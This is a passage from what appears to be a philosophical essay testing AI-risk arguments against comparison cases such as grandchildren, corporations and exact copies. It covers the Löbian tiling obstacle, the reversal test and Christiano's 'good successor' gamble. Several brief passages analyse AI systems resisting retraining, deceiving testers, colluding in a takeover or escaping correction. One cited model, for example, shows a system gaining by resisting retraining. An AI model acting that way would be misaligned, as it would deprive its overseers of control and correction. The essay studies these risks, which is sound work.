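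Carlsmith doesn't hold this view or attribute it to Yudkowsky. He thinks a great many people, even with unlimited power, would create a future far better than one full of paperclips. He argues that Yudkowsky's premises push us towards distrusting everyone unless we weaken a premise or add some fact about people that blocks that conclusion.

Any such addition might help with AI too. Suppose people want only so much for themselves and their families, and would devote the rest of a vast future to what is good for everyone. Carlsmith asks why we couldn't then build an AI whose values level off in the same way. And if differences between people turn out not to be ruinous even at the extreme, that would be a clue about which differences between people and machines we need to fear.

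He suspects that much of the trouble comes from imagining anyone with complete control of the future. Yudkowsky's standard for a fully aligned AI system is that we could safely let it optimise all the galaxies without human input. Almost nobody would meet it. We get along with our neighbours partly because we share some norms, but also because we never have to depend on what they would do as superintelligent dictators.

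Carlsmith thinks that dividing power among several AI systems would not be enough. A world of systems that want staples and systems that want drawing pins might be slightly better than a world with only one kind, but it might have no people in it. Adding more systems with different values, in the hope that one will share ours, doesn't help much either if the range of acceptable values is as narrow as the fragility thesis implies. He concludes that agents with good values need enough power to protect those values, though they don't need to rule.

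### Corporations and a growing population

In her list of gaps in the case for AI risk, Grace applies the argument to corporations. Corporations pursue goals, chiefly profit, and can do things that no individual can. Nobody knows how to make profit coincide with what is good for people, and successful corporations gain money and influence. By the same reasoning, corporations would take control of the future and make it about as bad as an empty universe. Grace agrees that corporations cause real problems, but people don't generally expect those problems to destroy everything of value.

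She considers some obvious replies. Corporations consist of people, who can restrain them. Corporations also may not be clever enough to take over, or may not act together. She answers that if these facts protect us from corporations, anyone making the argument about AI has to mention them and show that they won't protect us from machines.

A corporation fits the full argument better than a grandchild does. It may pursue one narrow measure energetically and neglect whatever it can without penalty, such as a river downstream of its factory. But a court can fine it, its customers can leave and its staff can refuse to cooperate, so the premise about control doesn't hold. Our verdict is also less secure than it is for a grandchild, because large corporations are only a few centuries old and some people think they are already doing lasting damage.

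A reader of Carlsmith's essay proposed ordinary population growth as another comparison case. The reader grants that you would probably fare badly if every powerful being were indifferent to your welfare, but disputes the stronger claim that adding powerful beings who don't share your values is always bad for you, and worse the more of them there are. If people really have different values, every birth adds such a being. With 8 billion people instead of 800 million, your share of the world's power is a tenth as large, but the reader doubts that you would be better off in the smaller population.

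An equal share of total output can plausibly grow as the population does, if a larger population brings more trade, specialists and inventions. If ten times as many people produce fifteen times as much, each person's share is 50% larger than before, even though it is only a tenth as large a fraction of the total.

The reader then imagines two worlds that include AI systems. The first has 80 billion agents of roughly human ability, 90 per cent of them AI systems. In the second, 8 billion people live alongside 8 billion AI systems that are on average nine times as powerful as a person. People hold about a tenth of the power in both worlds. The reader doubts that either would be worse for us than a world with only the 8 billion people, unless the AI systems were warlike, stood outside our culture or formed a natural coalition against us.

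Those exceptions are large. New people arrive as babies, spread over millions of families, and older people teach them the local customs before they have any power. Copies of one AI model could arrive all at once and might have more in common with each other than with us. The standard here is also your own interest, and you might do very well among successors who were slowly filling the rest of the universe with something worthless.

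### Which cases clash

The table puts these cases together with examples of evolved and trained successors.

| Who fills the blank | Different values? | Control that nobody can correct? | Hard optimisation for one set of values? | Verdict before the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Our grandchildren | Yes | No | No | Most people expect an acceptable future |
| Ourselves after reading a book | Slightly | No | No | Harmless |
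| Corporations | Yes | No | Partly | Sometimes harmful, seldom thought ruinous |
| A larger human population | Yes | No | No | Not ruinous |
| Modern people, as successors of people 50,000 years ago | Yes | No | No | Probably acceptable to them, but we can't ask |
| Current AI models | Probably, in ways we can't fully describe | Not so far | Unclear | None about a future in their hands |
| One person with unlimited power | Yes | Yes | Yes | People disagree |

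The three-line argument conflicts with the first four verdicts. Its premises include nothing about such facts as grandchildren sharing power or corporations obeying courts, so those facts make no difference to it. As it stands, then, the argument gives us no good reason to expect the worst of any successor.

The full argument doesn't conflict with our verdicts on any of the first four cases, because at least one premise is false in each. All three premises are true of the person with unlimited power, but most of us have never formed a verdict on that case, and those who have disagree. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about it, while others would think of Stalin and be less hopeful.

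The case of evolved successors is weak for a different reason. Another reader of Carlsmith's essay imagines Neanderthals wondering, a few hundred thousand years ago, whether they would still be around today. They aren't, and the reader doubts that this made the world's history much less valuable. But everyone who now judges the outcome belongs to the species that survived. This reader judges it by whether anyone is left who wants to increase welfare and can, and a Neanderthal might have used a different standard.

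Current AI models can't serve as comparison cases, because the dispute is about what would happen if they controlled the future. But they do show that the premise about control can be false of a trained successor. When OpenAI's tests found that GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than the previous model, the company could still withhold it.

We can change the example of the book so that the full argument comes closer to conflicting with what most people would judge. Suppose you have unlimited power and would use it well by your own standards, but before using it you read a dull novel that alters your values very slightly. The premises about control and optimisation are true by stipulation, and most people would still say that the novel hadn't ruined the future. This is probably the best comparison case for the full argument. But our confidence in that judgment comes from ordinary life, where slight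 changes in people have slight effects, and the fragility thesis is about what happens when someone has far more power than anyone in ordinary life.

### A standard that an exact copy fails

The simplest successor to use for comparison is an exact copy of its originator. If the copy fails some standard, a difference in values can't be the reason.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a formal example in 2013, while studying when a machine that redesigns itself or builds other machines could trust the next one. Abram Demski, who works on the same problem, says in *Seeking Collaborators* that a set of properties *tiles* if no self-modification will change them when a predecessor and its successor both have them. The name suggests a pattern of identical tiles that could continue forever.

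Imagine an originator that is extremely careful. It acts only when it can prove, in a formal system *T*, that the action will achieve its goal. *T* consists of axioms and rules that cover arithmetic and the relevant facts about the world. The originator is thinking of building a successor with the same goal, the same system and the same rule about acting only on proof. It can't check the successor's actions one by one, because the successor will meet situations that the originator hasn't foreseen. It therefore needs a general guarantee:

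1. The successor will take an action only if *T* proves that the action achieves the goal.
2. If *T* proves that an action achieves the goal, then the action does achieve it.
3. So every action the successor takes will achieve the goal.

The originator has to prove the second step within *T*, and in general it can't. The step looks harmless because the originator relies on *T* for everything it does, so it would be odd for it to doubt what *T* proves.

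Write □φ for "*T* proves φ". The second step has the form □φ → φ, which means "if *T* proves φ, then φ is true". The logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that

if *T* proves □φ → φ, then *T* proves φ.

One proof uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a system of this kind is inconsistent if it proves its own consistency. Suppose that *T* proves □φ → φ, and add "φ is false" to *T* as a new axiom. The enlarged system can prove that *T* doesn't prove φ. But *T* fails to prove φ exactly when the enlarged system is consistent. The enlarged system has therefore proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Since adding "φ is false" to *T* leads to a contradiction, *T* proves φ.

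The originator can therefore prove the second step only for actions that *T* already proves will succeed. It has no general guarantee for actions it hasn't foreseen, so it can't approve the successor, even though the successor has the same goal and reasons the same way. If *T* did prove the second step for every statement, by Löb's theorem it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1. As LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains, trust in this setting means a formal proof that the successor's conclusions will be true, and the *Löbian obstacle* is the inability to form such trust.

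One way round the obstacle is to build each successor to believe slightly less than its predecessor. In a sequence of systems, *T*₀ is a basic system, *T*₁ is *T*₀ plus the axiom that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, *T*₂ is *T*₁ plus the same axiom about *T*₁, and so on. An originator that uses *T*₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses *T*₉₉, which can approve one that uses *T*₉₈. After a hundred generations, the line reaches a successor that uses *T*₀, and it can't approve a successor that uses any of these systems.

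Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also explored making the level an unknown number, κ. An agent at level κ can trust a successor at level κ − 1, and both can follow the same rules because neither knows what κ is.

An agent can also trust its successor too much. Suppose the goal is for someone to press a button eventually, and every agent can prove that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed. The first agent leaves the job to the second, the second leaves it to the third, and so on, and nobody ever presses the button.

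Other researchers no longer demand proof. A *logical inductor* is a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes for longer. MATS's *Abram Demski* describes a project to work out when one inductor, representing human progress in science and philosophy, should trust another, representing progress in AI.

Demski and two colleagues later proved that an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if its probabilities are coherent and it knows every logical consequence of what it knows. No real agent knows that much, so *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* allows the agent to be somewhat wrong about which choices its future self will find best. If this error loses the agent at most ε in value, no self-modification looks better than staying the same by more than ε. But unless the error shrinks towards zero as the agent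 learns, the agent may always see some reason to change itself.

In the Löbian obstacle, the originator fails to prove that an exact copy of itself is safe, but this doesn't show that the copy is dangerous. People seldom ask for proof before they trust someone. But writers on AI sometimes ask for guarantees, as Wentworth did when he compared himself to a bridge engineer. If a successor can't give such a guarantee, we should check whether an exact copy of ourselves could give one before we blame the successor's values.

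### How far a clash should move us

When a premise and a verdict clash, at least one of them is false, but we can't tell which from the clash alone. How much we should change our minds depends on how confident we were in each beforehand.

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that any successor with slightly different values will ruin the future, and a 90 per cent chance that a future in the hands of human descendants will be acceptable. She treats the two claims as independent. Then she realises that human descendants are certain to have slightly different values, so the claims can't both be true.

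| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| G and D are both true | 54% | 0% |
| G is true and D is false | 6% | 13% |
| G is false and D is true | 36% | 78% |
| G and D are both false | 4% | 9% |

She rules out the first possibility and divides each of the others by 0.46, their combined probability, so that they add up to 100 per cent. Her confidence in G falls from 60 per cent to 13. Her confidence in D also falls, from 90 per cent to 78, so she should worry a little more about human descendants.

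A quicker method gives the same answer. If *d* is the probability of D, the clash multiplies the odds on G by 1 − *d*. Her odds on G were 60 to 40, or 1.5. Multiplying by 0.1 gives 0.15, a probability of 13 per cent.

If she had started with D at only 50 per cent, she would have multiplied the odds by 0.5, giving 0.75. G would then have fallen only to 43 per cent, while D would have fallen to 29 per cent. The comparison with human descendants is therefore much less persuasive to someone who shares Hanson's fear of cultural drift than to someone who has never had doubts about her descendants.

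She might also doubt the parallel. Perhaps G is true only of successors with unlimited power, in which case it is compatible with D. Then G, D and the claim that G covers ordinary human descendants can't all be true. If she gives the third claim probability *p* and treats it as independent of the others, ruling out that combination multiplies the odds on G by 1 − *pd*. With *p* at 50 per cent and *d* back at 90, the multiplier is 0.55, and her confidence in G falls only from 60 per cent to 45. Her confidence in the parallel falls from 50 per cent to 32. This fits Juthe's view that the force of a parallel argument depends on how clearly it is parallel, as well as on how clearly its premises are true and its conclusion false.

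How much a second comparison case adds depends on whether her verdict on it is independent of the first. If she had two independent verdicts, each at 90 per cent and each clashing with G, she would multiply the odds of G by 0.1 twice, and its probability would fall to about 1.5 per cent. But her verdicts on grandchildren and great-grandchildren rest on nearly the same reasons. If she is wrong about one, she is probably wrong about the other, so the great-grandchildren add little. And if she already had her grandchildren in mind when she settled on 60 per cent for G, she has taken that clash into account and shouldn't count it again.

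## Judge the result and know when the test fails

Suppose an argument implies that both a machine and a grandchild would lose the value we care about, but we are confident that the grandchild will be fine. We can drop or weaken a premise, accept the conclusion for every successor, or find a premise that is true of the machine but false of the grandchild. Each response has a drawback.

### Drop or weaken a premise

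The simplest repair is to drop the premise that differences in values matter greatly, but then we lose our objection to handing the future to someone who enjoys cruelty. We could instead say that differences matter greatly when a successor has complete control and pursues its values to the limit. The argument then no longer applies to the grandchild, but it also doesn't apply to the machine until somebody shows that the machine will have such control.

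Carlsmith lists the commitments that push Yudkowsky's reasoning towards distrust of everyone, including the claims that clever enough agents seek power, that somebody will optimise the future very hard, and that reflection can lead almost anywhere. Carlsmith thinks all of them are open to question, but giving one up affects the argument about machines as well as the one about the grandchild. Suppose we decide that people's values would converge on reflection. If that is because careful thought leads any reasoner to the truth about right and wrong, a careful machine should reach the same values, and we have less reason to fear it. If it is only because human brains are alike, the machine is still a worry, and somebody has to show that our brains are alike enough for our values to converge.

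### Accept the verdict for every successor

Carlsmith concludes that if human values will drift until our descendants' world is worthless by our standards, anyone who cares about the future has a reason to seek more influence over human descendants too. The drift wouldn't be a reason to relax about AI, because finding the same danger in human descendants doesn't reduce the danger from AI.

Carlsmith is uncomfortable with this conclusion. Hanson has compared such influence to brainwashing and lobotomy. Carlsmith answers with a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, a paperclipper. You divert it towards another button, which creates Bill, who thinks morality is a matter of duties. You haven't brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. But Carlsmith still takes seriously the question of what gives you the right to divert the boulder, and he thinks people who try to align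 AI systems should too.

The boulder determines who will exist. Changing the values of someone who already exists is harder to defend, and Carlsmith notes that AI training looks more like this than like creating a mind from scratch. The same applies to a grandchild who is already ten. Her grandparents can give her books and arguments, and she can argue back. Giving her a drug that made her agree with them would be harder to defend, even if she ended up with the same opinions.

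In the sense that concerns Carlsmith in *Being nicer than Clippy*, someone is "misaligned" if we shouldn't trust them to optimise the universe hard for their values on reflection. You can accept that verdict about everyone and still trust people in ordinary matters, for example by lending a neighbour your car.

The argument gives everyone the same reason to seek control. Suppose ten equally strong groups each think the other nine would make the future worthless. If they fight for sole control, each has a one-in-ten chance of getting everything. If they divide the resources equally, each is certain to get a tenth. For a group that values the future in proportion to the resources it controls, fighting and sharing are equally good before we count the damage from fighting. So even groups that distrust each other's values can have a reason to share, provided the others will keep the agreement.

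### Find a difference between the successors

Someone who trusts grandchildren but not machines needs to identify a difference between them that makes one of the argument's premises false for grandchildren, or at least much less likely to be true. It isn't enough that grandchildren are more familiar.

Our grandchildren have brains like ours and grow up among people. This shared inheritance weakens the argument, because someone who grew up among people is unlikely to lack boredom or friendship altogether. But it doesn't block the argument if the successor optimises as hard as it can. For example, classical and negative utilitarians want very different futures, though Carlsmith points out that they often share a style of thinking and even blogging communities.

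Hanson thinks machines will resemble us too, because companies will design them to fit roles that people have shaped, and because law and social pressure will restrain them. Carlsmith replies that Hanson moves too quickly from fitting into the economy to having similar values. A spy, for example, can do excellent work in a foreign ministry for twenty years without sharing its values. Carlsmith also doubts that laws would still protect people if AI systems held most of the hard power.

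Speed isn't among the argument's premises, though machines may also change much faster than families do. In the earlier example of drifting values, 50 turns reduce agreement with the first generation by the same amount whether they take 1,250 years or a week. Speed still matters because faster change leaves less time to notice and correct a mistake. Slow change gives people more chances to object, but they may not take them, because each generation in the example agrees almost completely with the next and every step could look harmless. Slowness therefore weakens the argument only if somebody remembers where the changes began, and even then it doesn't defeat it.

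The concentration of power matters more. Our grandchildren's generation will eventually control everything, and we won't be there to correct it, but no single grandchild will have all that control, and they will disagree with one another. If ten people each control a tenth of the world's resources, and each ignores a different one of ten good things, every good thing still has nine supporters. Dividing power this way blocks the argument if it depends on one set of values controlling everything, but it doesn't protect a good thing that all ten people ignore.

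AI systems might also be divided. A reader of Carlsmith's essay on Hanson pointed out that clever people could band together against everyone else, but don't, because they have different interests and don't think of themselves as a group. Anyone who plans a violent takeover also has to tell others, any of whom might expose it. Another reader replied that this assumes many of the systems are robustly aligned, and that otherwise the result might look much the same to us.

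How much protection a larger number of systems provides also depends on whether they decide independently. Suppose each system that hears of a plot has a 2 per cent chance of exposing it. If 100 systems decide independently, the chance that none of them exposes it is about 13 per cent. If they are copies of one model and always decide alike, that chance is 98 per cent.

One premise of the argument is that nobody can correct the successor, so the argument fails for as long as someone can. But the successor may want to prevent correction. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), a mathematical study of bargains between people and AI systems, finds that even a system whose goal has a limit can have reason to do so. Suppose a system gets 80 per cent of what it wants from its agreed share, and will lose all of that if people retrain it. A one-in-four chance of retraining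 lowers what it can expect to 60 per cent, so it gains by resisting even if it has no use for more resources. Teenagers also resist correction, but they aren't more capable than everyone who might correct them.

The last candidate is whether the older generation survives alongside its successors. A grandmother may live alongside her grandchildren for decades, whereas a machine that took over might kill her. In setting out Hanson's critique, Carlsmith distinguishes the fear that AI systems will kill people from the fear that their values will make the future worth almost nothing. Either could happen without the other, since a successor might kill us all and build something wonderful, or look after every living person and fill other galaxies with something worthless.

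Killing us would be a loss even if our replacements were better. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, uses the Book of Job as an example. God lets Satan destroy Job's family, then gives Job ten more children and twice as many animals as before. Job still has reason to regret what happened, because the new children don't make up for the dead ones. Nebel connects this with the philosopher G. A. Cohen's principle that we have reason to preserve existing valuable things even when we could replace them with things of equal or greater value.

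Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, discuss a related idea from Bernard Williams. If we hear that human beings are in a burning building, we rush to save them without asking what else is valuable about them. Williams concludes that being human is a basic reason for people to favour someone, even if humans have no special importance to the universe. Pugh and colleagues compare this with saving your brother from drowning instead of two strangers. But it would be wrong to save one person instead of two because the one shares your race, so a defender of partiality has to explain why only some attachments justify it. Pugh and colleagues conclude that even a defensible partiality for humanity could at most limit how far we enhance ourselves.

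If we apply their conclusion to other successors, partiality gives us a reason to insist that people survive, but not to forbid successors. Survival addresses the fear of being killed, but it only weakens the argument that the future will be worthless, since the survivors might have a tiny part of it. It would weaken that argument more if the survivors kept enough power to object to what happened elsewhere.

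### Is the trouble power rather than values?

Carlsmith suggests that much of what looks like a problem about values is really about the balance of power, because complete control would be frightening in anyone's hands. If we wouldn't trust a machine to be God, he asks, how much of that is "a 'human values' thing"? Among people, laws, rivals and other checks help maintain the balance of power.

Carlsmith doesn't find this very reassuring, because AI may upset the balance. Yudkowsky thinks AI systems might strike bargains with each other and live in comparative peace, while people would have almost nothing to trade and no way to defend themselves. Carlsmith disputes some details but is sympathetic to the general worry. He also rejects the hope that complicated values will be safe because human values are complicated. There are an enormous number of complicated sets of values, most of which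 may be nothing like ours.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* supports the point about trade. In its model, the value of people's cooperation falls to zero as AI systems stop depending on it, no matter how many systems there are.

Concern for people can help, but even systems that have it may leave the giving to others. Every system that cares about people values a gift to them, whoever makes it, so each would prefer that another system give. The paper shows that in equilibrium a system gives only if every system that cares more has already given all it has. In a constructed example, two systems each value a unit they keep at 1. If people already have *x* units, one system values another unit for them at 5/√*x* and the other at 4/√*x*. If the more caring system has plenty, it gives until 5/√*x* = 1, when people have 25 units. The other gives nothing, because it values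 a further gift at 0.8. If the two acted together, they would give until their combined value for another unit, 9/√*x*, fell to 1, when people would have 81 units.

More systems can also mean more chances that one of them cares too little. For any given human share, the paper derives a minimum level of concern. If even one system with its own resources is at or below that minimum, the human share falls to the given share or lower in finite time. This is a theorem about a model, and real AI systems may keep needing people for a long time. But it shows that having many AI systems isn't a safeguard by itself.

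Our treatment of the very old suggests that among people too, safety depends on more than power. A woman of 95 with no money has little to offer in trade and couldn't defend herself against her grandchildren. The law protects her, but so do their affection and their sense of what they owe her. If we trust grandchildren partly for this reason, we are relying on their values as well as on the balance of power.

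### What the test cannot do

The test examines an argument, so it can't refute a conclusion that someone holds for other reasons. Carlsmith imagines that Bob, unlike you, likes to murder people. If you argued only that Bob is different and that different people are dangerous, your argument would also imply that the harmless family next door is dangerous, and the test would expose the mistake. You would still be right to keep your children away from Bob, because he likes to murder people. Similarly, someone may fear a particular AI model because it deceived people in its developer's tests, and comparing the model with grandchildren doesn't weaken that evidence.

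One example of a harmless grandchild is also weak evidence against the weaker claim that successors will *probably* ruin the future. To judge that claim about AI, we would need to know what training usually produces and how much power the resulting systems will have.

The test has little force when the verdict on the comparison case is in doubt, as Hanson now doubts the verdict on human descendants. Someone who agrees with Moorhouse and MacAskill that most good futures would miss most of the value within reach already accepts a bleak verdict on grandchildren, at least by that demanding standard. They won't reject the argument for implying the same verdict.

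### Reasoning that excuses every successor

We can also apply the test to a reassuring argument by filling the blank with a successor that wants as much suffering as possible and checking whether the argument implies that this successor is acceptable.

| Reason not to worry | True of our grandchildren? | True of suffering-maximisers with complete control? |
|---|---|---|
| They will be glad that we didn't shape them more | Probably | Yes |
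| Values have always changed | Yes | Yes |
| They will inherit our culture | Yes | They could |
| They will be well adapted to their circumstances | Probably | They could be |
| Others will be able to stop them if they do harm | To a large extent | No |
| We would accept their values on reflection | Probably, for the most part | No |

A successor that maximised suffering could know all our books, thrive for a billion years and be delighted with its origins. So a reason that would excuse this successor isn't enough to excuse any other. The reasons that wouldn't excuse it, such as other people's power to intervene or our own considered approval, are also the ones that need evidence.

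The accusation of prejudice has the same weakness. Hanson says that people who fear AI systems treat them as an alien "other", and he describes this as "hate" and "intolerance". Carlsmith takes the danger seriously, since people have often mistaken harmless difference for a threat. But he observes that we usually explain why racism is wrong by pointing to something its victims share with everyone else, such as their humanity. We also draw lines all the time. We eat apples but not babies, and we wouldn't give the vote to a toy programmed to say a candidate's name. To show that a fear is mere prejudice, we have to show that the difference behind it doesn't matter, and a wish to cause suffering obviously matters.

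We can be surer of our verdict on suffering-maximisers than of any verdict on grandchildren, so this clash should change our view more. Suppose a man is 70 per cent sure that no successor's values can make the future bad, and 99 per cent sure that suffering-maximisers would. If he treated the two claims as independent before noticing that they can't both be true, his probability for the first should fall from 70 per cent to about 2 per cent.

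Few people would defend suffering-maximisers, but *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes growing support for letting AI systems succeed humanity. Some of these "AI successionists" explicitly oppose human torment and destruction, so they wouldn't accept every successor. The paper also mentions Way of the Future, a 2015 attempt to found a religion that would worship a godhead based on AI. If the only reason to worship such a being were its power, there would be just as much reason to worship a powerful suffering-maximiser.

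### Checking for bias towards present values

Our verdicts may also come from attachment to whatever we have now. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a study of California electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with reliable service, 60.2 per cent chose what they already had, and 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group was used to. In the other group, 58.3 per cent chose their existing service and 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable one. Bostrom and Ord call an irrational preference for the existing state of affairs *status quo bias*.

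Their *reversal test* is a way to look for it. If you think increasing something would be bad, you then ask whether reducing it would be good. If you think that would be bad too, you need to explain why the present amount is best. If you can't, you have reason to suspect bias. Suppose a man thinks the future will be worse if his grandchildren care more about animals than he does. He should ask whether it would be better if they cared less. If he says no, he has to explain why people of his generation happen to care exactly the right amount.

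Bostrom and Ord argue that only a few of the possible settings can be better than all their neighbours, so it would be surprising if ours were one of them. This argument has the same weakness as the counting arguments about AI training, because how surprising this would be depends on how the setting came about. Bostrom and Ord allow for this, noting for example that natural selection has probably given people a good ratio of heart size to body size. They also accept that a change may cost too much to make, as a switch to metric units might in the United States, or that its risks may outweigh its likely benefits. Another reply is that we owe more to people who will exist anyway than to the better-off people we could create instead.

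Someone who measures loss by present values can also answer that, by his own standard, his present degree of concern for animals is exactly right and any change is for the worse. This answer passes the test, but he has to give up the claim that the change would be bad by any other standard. The test is more useful against someone who says he would still reject the change on reflection, because he then has to give a reason.

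The test is also less informative about large changes. Bostrom and Ord note that a wide range of settings is more likely than a narrow one to contain a best point. A society that cared only about novelty and a society that never got bored could easily both be worse than ours. The test therefore works better for judging grandchildren with slightly different opinions than machines with very different aims.

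A stronger version, the *double reversal test*, starts with a poison in the water supply that causes mild brain damage. Doctors offset the damage with a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence. Years later the poison begins to disappear, so people will become more intelligent than they were before it arrived. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord argue that if we welcome the extra intelligence in this case, we have a strong reason to think the therapy would have been good even if there had never been a poison.

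The same test would tell us little about compassion. If a poison dulled people's compassion and a therapy restored it, they would have extra compassion once the poison had gone. But they would judge it by values that the therapy had helped to shape, so their refusal to give it up would be weak evidence that it was an improvement. We have to ask the question before anyone's values change.

Bostrom and Ord also apply the test to power over later generations. Anyone who thinks it would be bad for parents to have more influence over what their children are like should ask whether less would be good. The philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement because he wants parents to be "open to the unbidden", seems to think it would, so his view may pass the test.

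Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the test is useful in fewer cases than Bostrom and Ord believe, and that they overlook one way of meeting the burden of proof. Janhonen, in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, suggests that our preference for the familiar probably has some lasting adaptive value. That may be true, but Bostrom and Ord already pointed out that selection favours fitness rather than well-being.

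Nebel's deeper objection is that a bias towards the status quo is sometimes rational. If Cohen is right, either raising or lowering human intelligence might damage something valuable that already exists, such as our present ways of life. Someone who opposes both changes would then have a reason that Bostrom and Ord's test should accept, though other reasons might outweigh it. Pugh and colleagues suspect that Cohen's principle may itself come from status quo bias. Nebel agrees that the principle supports the bias, but denies that this makes it irrational.

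Nebel defends only some attachments to the present. He imagines a genie who offers to move British traffic to the right side of the road at no cost, reversing every sign and making sure drivers remember the new rule. Many people would say that Parliament has no reason to prefer the left just because people drive there now. Losing a language or a friendship is different, because each is valuable in itself. Even then, Cohen's principle protects things that exist, so it gives us a reason to keep a current language alive, and perhaps to teach it to our grandchildren, but no direct reason to make people who don't yet exist share all our opinions.

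## Decide whether a successor with other values can be as good

A farmer leaves her land to a nephew who hates farming, and he turns it into a music school. By her present values something is lost, but by an impartial standard the land may do more good than before, so a change in values needn't be a loss. People who think value is fragile can answer that most aims would produce no good lives at all, so a change in values is at least a bad sign. How bad a sign depends on which changes are likely and on what makes a life good.

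### Aligned and good

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked in 2018 which AI systems would be good successors. He calls a system aligned if it tries to do what its operator wants. A system that buys you apples because it thinks you like them is still aligned, even if you prefer oranges. A *good successor* need not care what we want, as long as we have reason to be glad of what it does with the future.

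Christiano uses a gamble to define a good successor more exactly. A system qualifies if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI. If we score extinction at 0 and an aligned AI at 1, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor has to achieve at least nine-tenths of what an aligned AI would. An aligned AI passes this test easily, and Christiano wants to know which unaligned ones also pass.

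Zero may be the wrong score for extinction, because other civilisations might use the galaxies we would leave empty. If their use of those galaxies would be worth 0.2 on average, a successor that takes them all and achieves 0.1 is worse than no successor. One reader made this point about an AI that expands without creating anything of moral value.

Christiano guessed that an unaligned AI's flourishing would recover about a quarter of the value we lose by failing to align it, though he thought further reflection might move his estimate to zero or above 90 per cent. An average of a quarter could mean that one unaligned system in four is as good as an aligned one and the others are worthless, or that each is worth a quarter as much as an aligned one. Learning to recognise good successors would help a great deal in the first case but hardly at all in the second.

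He also separates two properties that people easily confuse, and *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* takes up this distinction. An AI system may have preferences whose satisfaction makes the world better. It may also be a *moral patient*, a being whose suffering matters for its own sake. A dog is a moral patient, but nobody would let it decide what to do with the galaxies. A system that felt nothing might use all its power to make others happy. Christiano wants people to treat conscious AI systems well, but fears that people who do so will also approve of whatever those systems choose to do. Developers will be able to build systems that are very good at seeming sympathetic, which makes this mistake more likely.

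Some of Christiano's readers doubted that a system could be good without being aligned in some sense. One wrote that we can be glad when a stranger enjoys things we don't, but hardly when a being lives to suffer or acts only from hatred. So any successor we call good must share some of our values, whether or not anyone designed it to. This is partly a dispute about the word "aligned", since Christiano uses it for a system that defers to us, which a good successor needn't do. But the reader is right that we have to use some standard of our own to call a successor good.

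Another reader proposed a very general standard, under which we can approve of a successor if we could imagine wanting what it wants after changing only inessential facts about ourselves. An opera lover could then approve of a successor that cares about some art no human can perceive, because she might have loved that art if her senses had been different. The reader admitted having no good answer as to which facts about us are essential.

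### Trading places with aliens

Christiano thinks that at least some unaligned systems would be good successors. His argument starts from the golden rule. He wants to relieve the suffering of people who can never help him in return, largely because he would want them to do the same if their situations were reversed. He feels much the same about aliens. If alignment is difficult, our relation to an unaligned AI may resemble our relation to aliens, except that we have all the power because we got here first. A good cosmic citizen might hand over control to such an AI rather than risk extinction or building something that nobody would be happy with.

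He would find this extremely compelling if the AI came from the same range of possible civilisations as we do. He imagines building such an AI by simulating the Earth. We restart the simulation until evolution produces an intelligent species with a civilisation. When that civilisation is slightly less mature than ours, we show its people the real world and give them control of it. They live in computers, so they might think a thousand times faster than we do and have little to fear from ecological disaster. Any AI they built would not be much faster than they were, which should make it easier for them to align.

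If every civilisation in the universe did this, each would give up its own world and gain another inside somebody else's simulation. Christiano thinks this would be much better than each accepting a 10 per cent chance of extinction. But some would take a world without giving one up. Suppose that 100 civilisations each have one world and only half are willing to hand theirs over. If those 50 choose their successors at random, about 25 worlds go to willing civilisations and 25 to unwilling ones. The unwilling kind then has about 75 of the 100 worlds.

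Christiano's remedy is to test the simulated people and hand over only to those who would do the same in our place. Each kind then keeps 50 worlds. If only one simulated civilisation in ten passes, finding one takes ten attempts on average. A civilisation that would hand over to anybody shouldn't pass; it must be one that would test its own successors too. This makes the test harder, because simulating a civilisation that runs full simulations of its own would take far more computing power than we have. Instead, we would have to predict what it would do.

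There may also be a selfish reason to take part. We may be the simulated people ourselves, with somebody testing us, and then our willingness to hand over control would get us out. This depends on whether the testers can tell real willingness from pretence. Christiano calls the scheme "completely insane" and says he has no real defence of it.

The plan is hopeless, but it gives an example of an unaligned successor that many people would accept. It also raises the question of how far a successor can differ from the example and still be good. Christiano doubts that it would matter if the planets in the simulation were 10 per cent smaller, or if we made some of the chance events in evolution favourable to life. A language model differs from us in much larger ways. It has no evolutionary history of its own, and it learned about kindness from text that we wrote, so the golden rule may not apply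 to it in the same way.

One reader asked whether Christiano was counting the same intuition twice. If he valued the aliens' welfare for its own sake and also favoured kindness as a policy that brings kindness in return, he might end up too generous. Christiano answered that his intuition comes before any detailed theory of values or decisions. If a theory of decisions turned out to explain the intuition, it would be weaker evidence about his values, though he might still accept some double counting.

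Despite all this, Christiano strongly prefers aligned AI, even to an unaligned system that is probably good. With an aligned AI we can keep thinking and hand over later, but we can't undo a handover. Suppose the future we would create ourselves is worth 1, and a candidate successor has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 1.2 and is otherwise worthless. Handing over now is worth 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96. If we have an aligned AI and can find out which kind the candidate is before deciding, we can expect 0.8 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.16. But if our attempt at alignment may fail, and failure is worth nothing, attempting it is better only if the chance of success is above about 83 per cent. This is why Christiano calls good successors a plausible Plan B.

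### Barnett's argument

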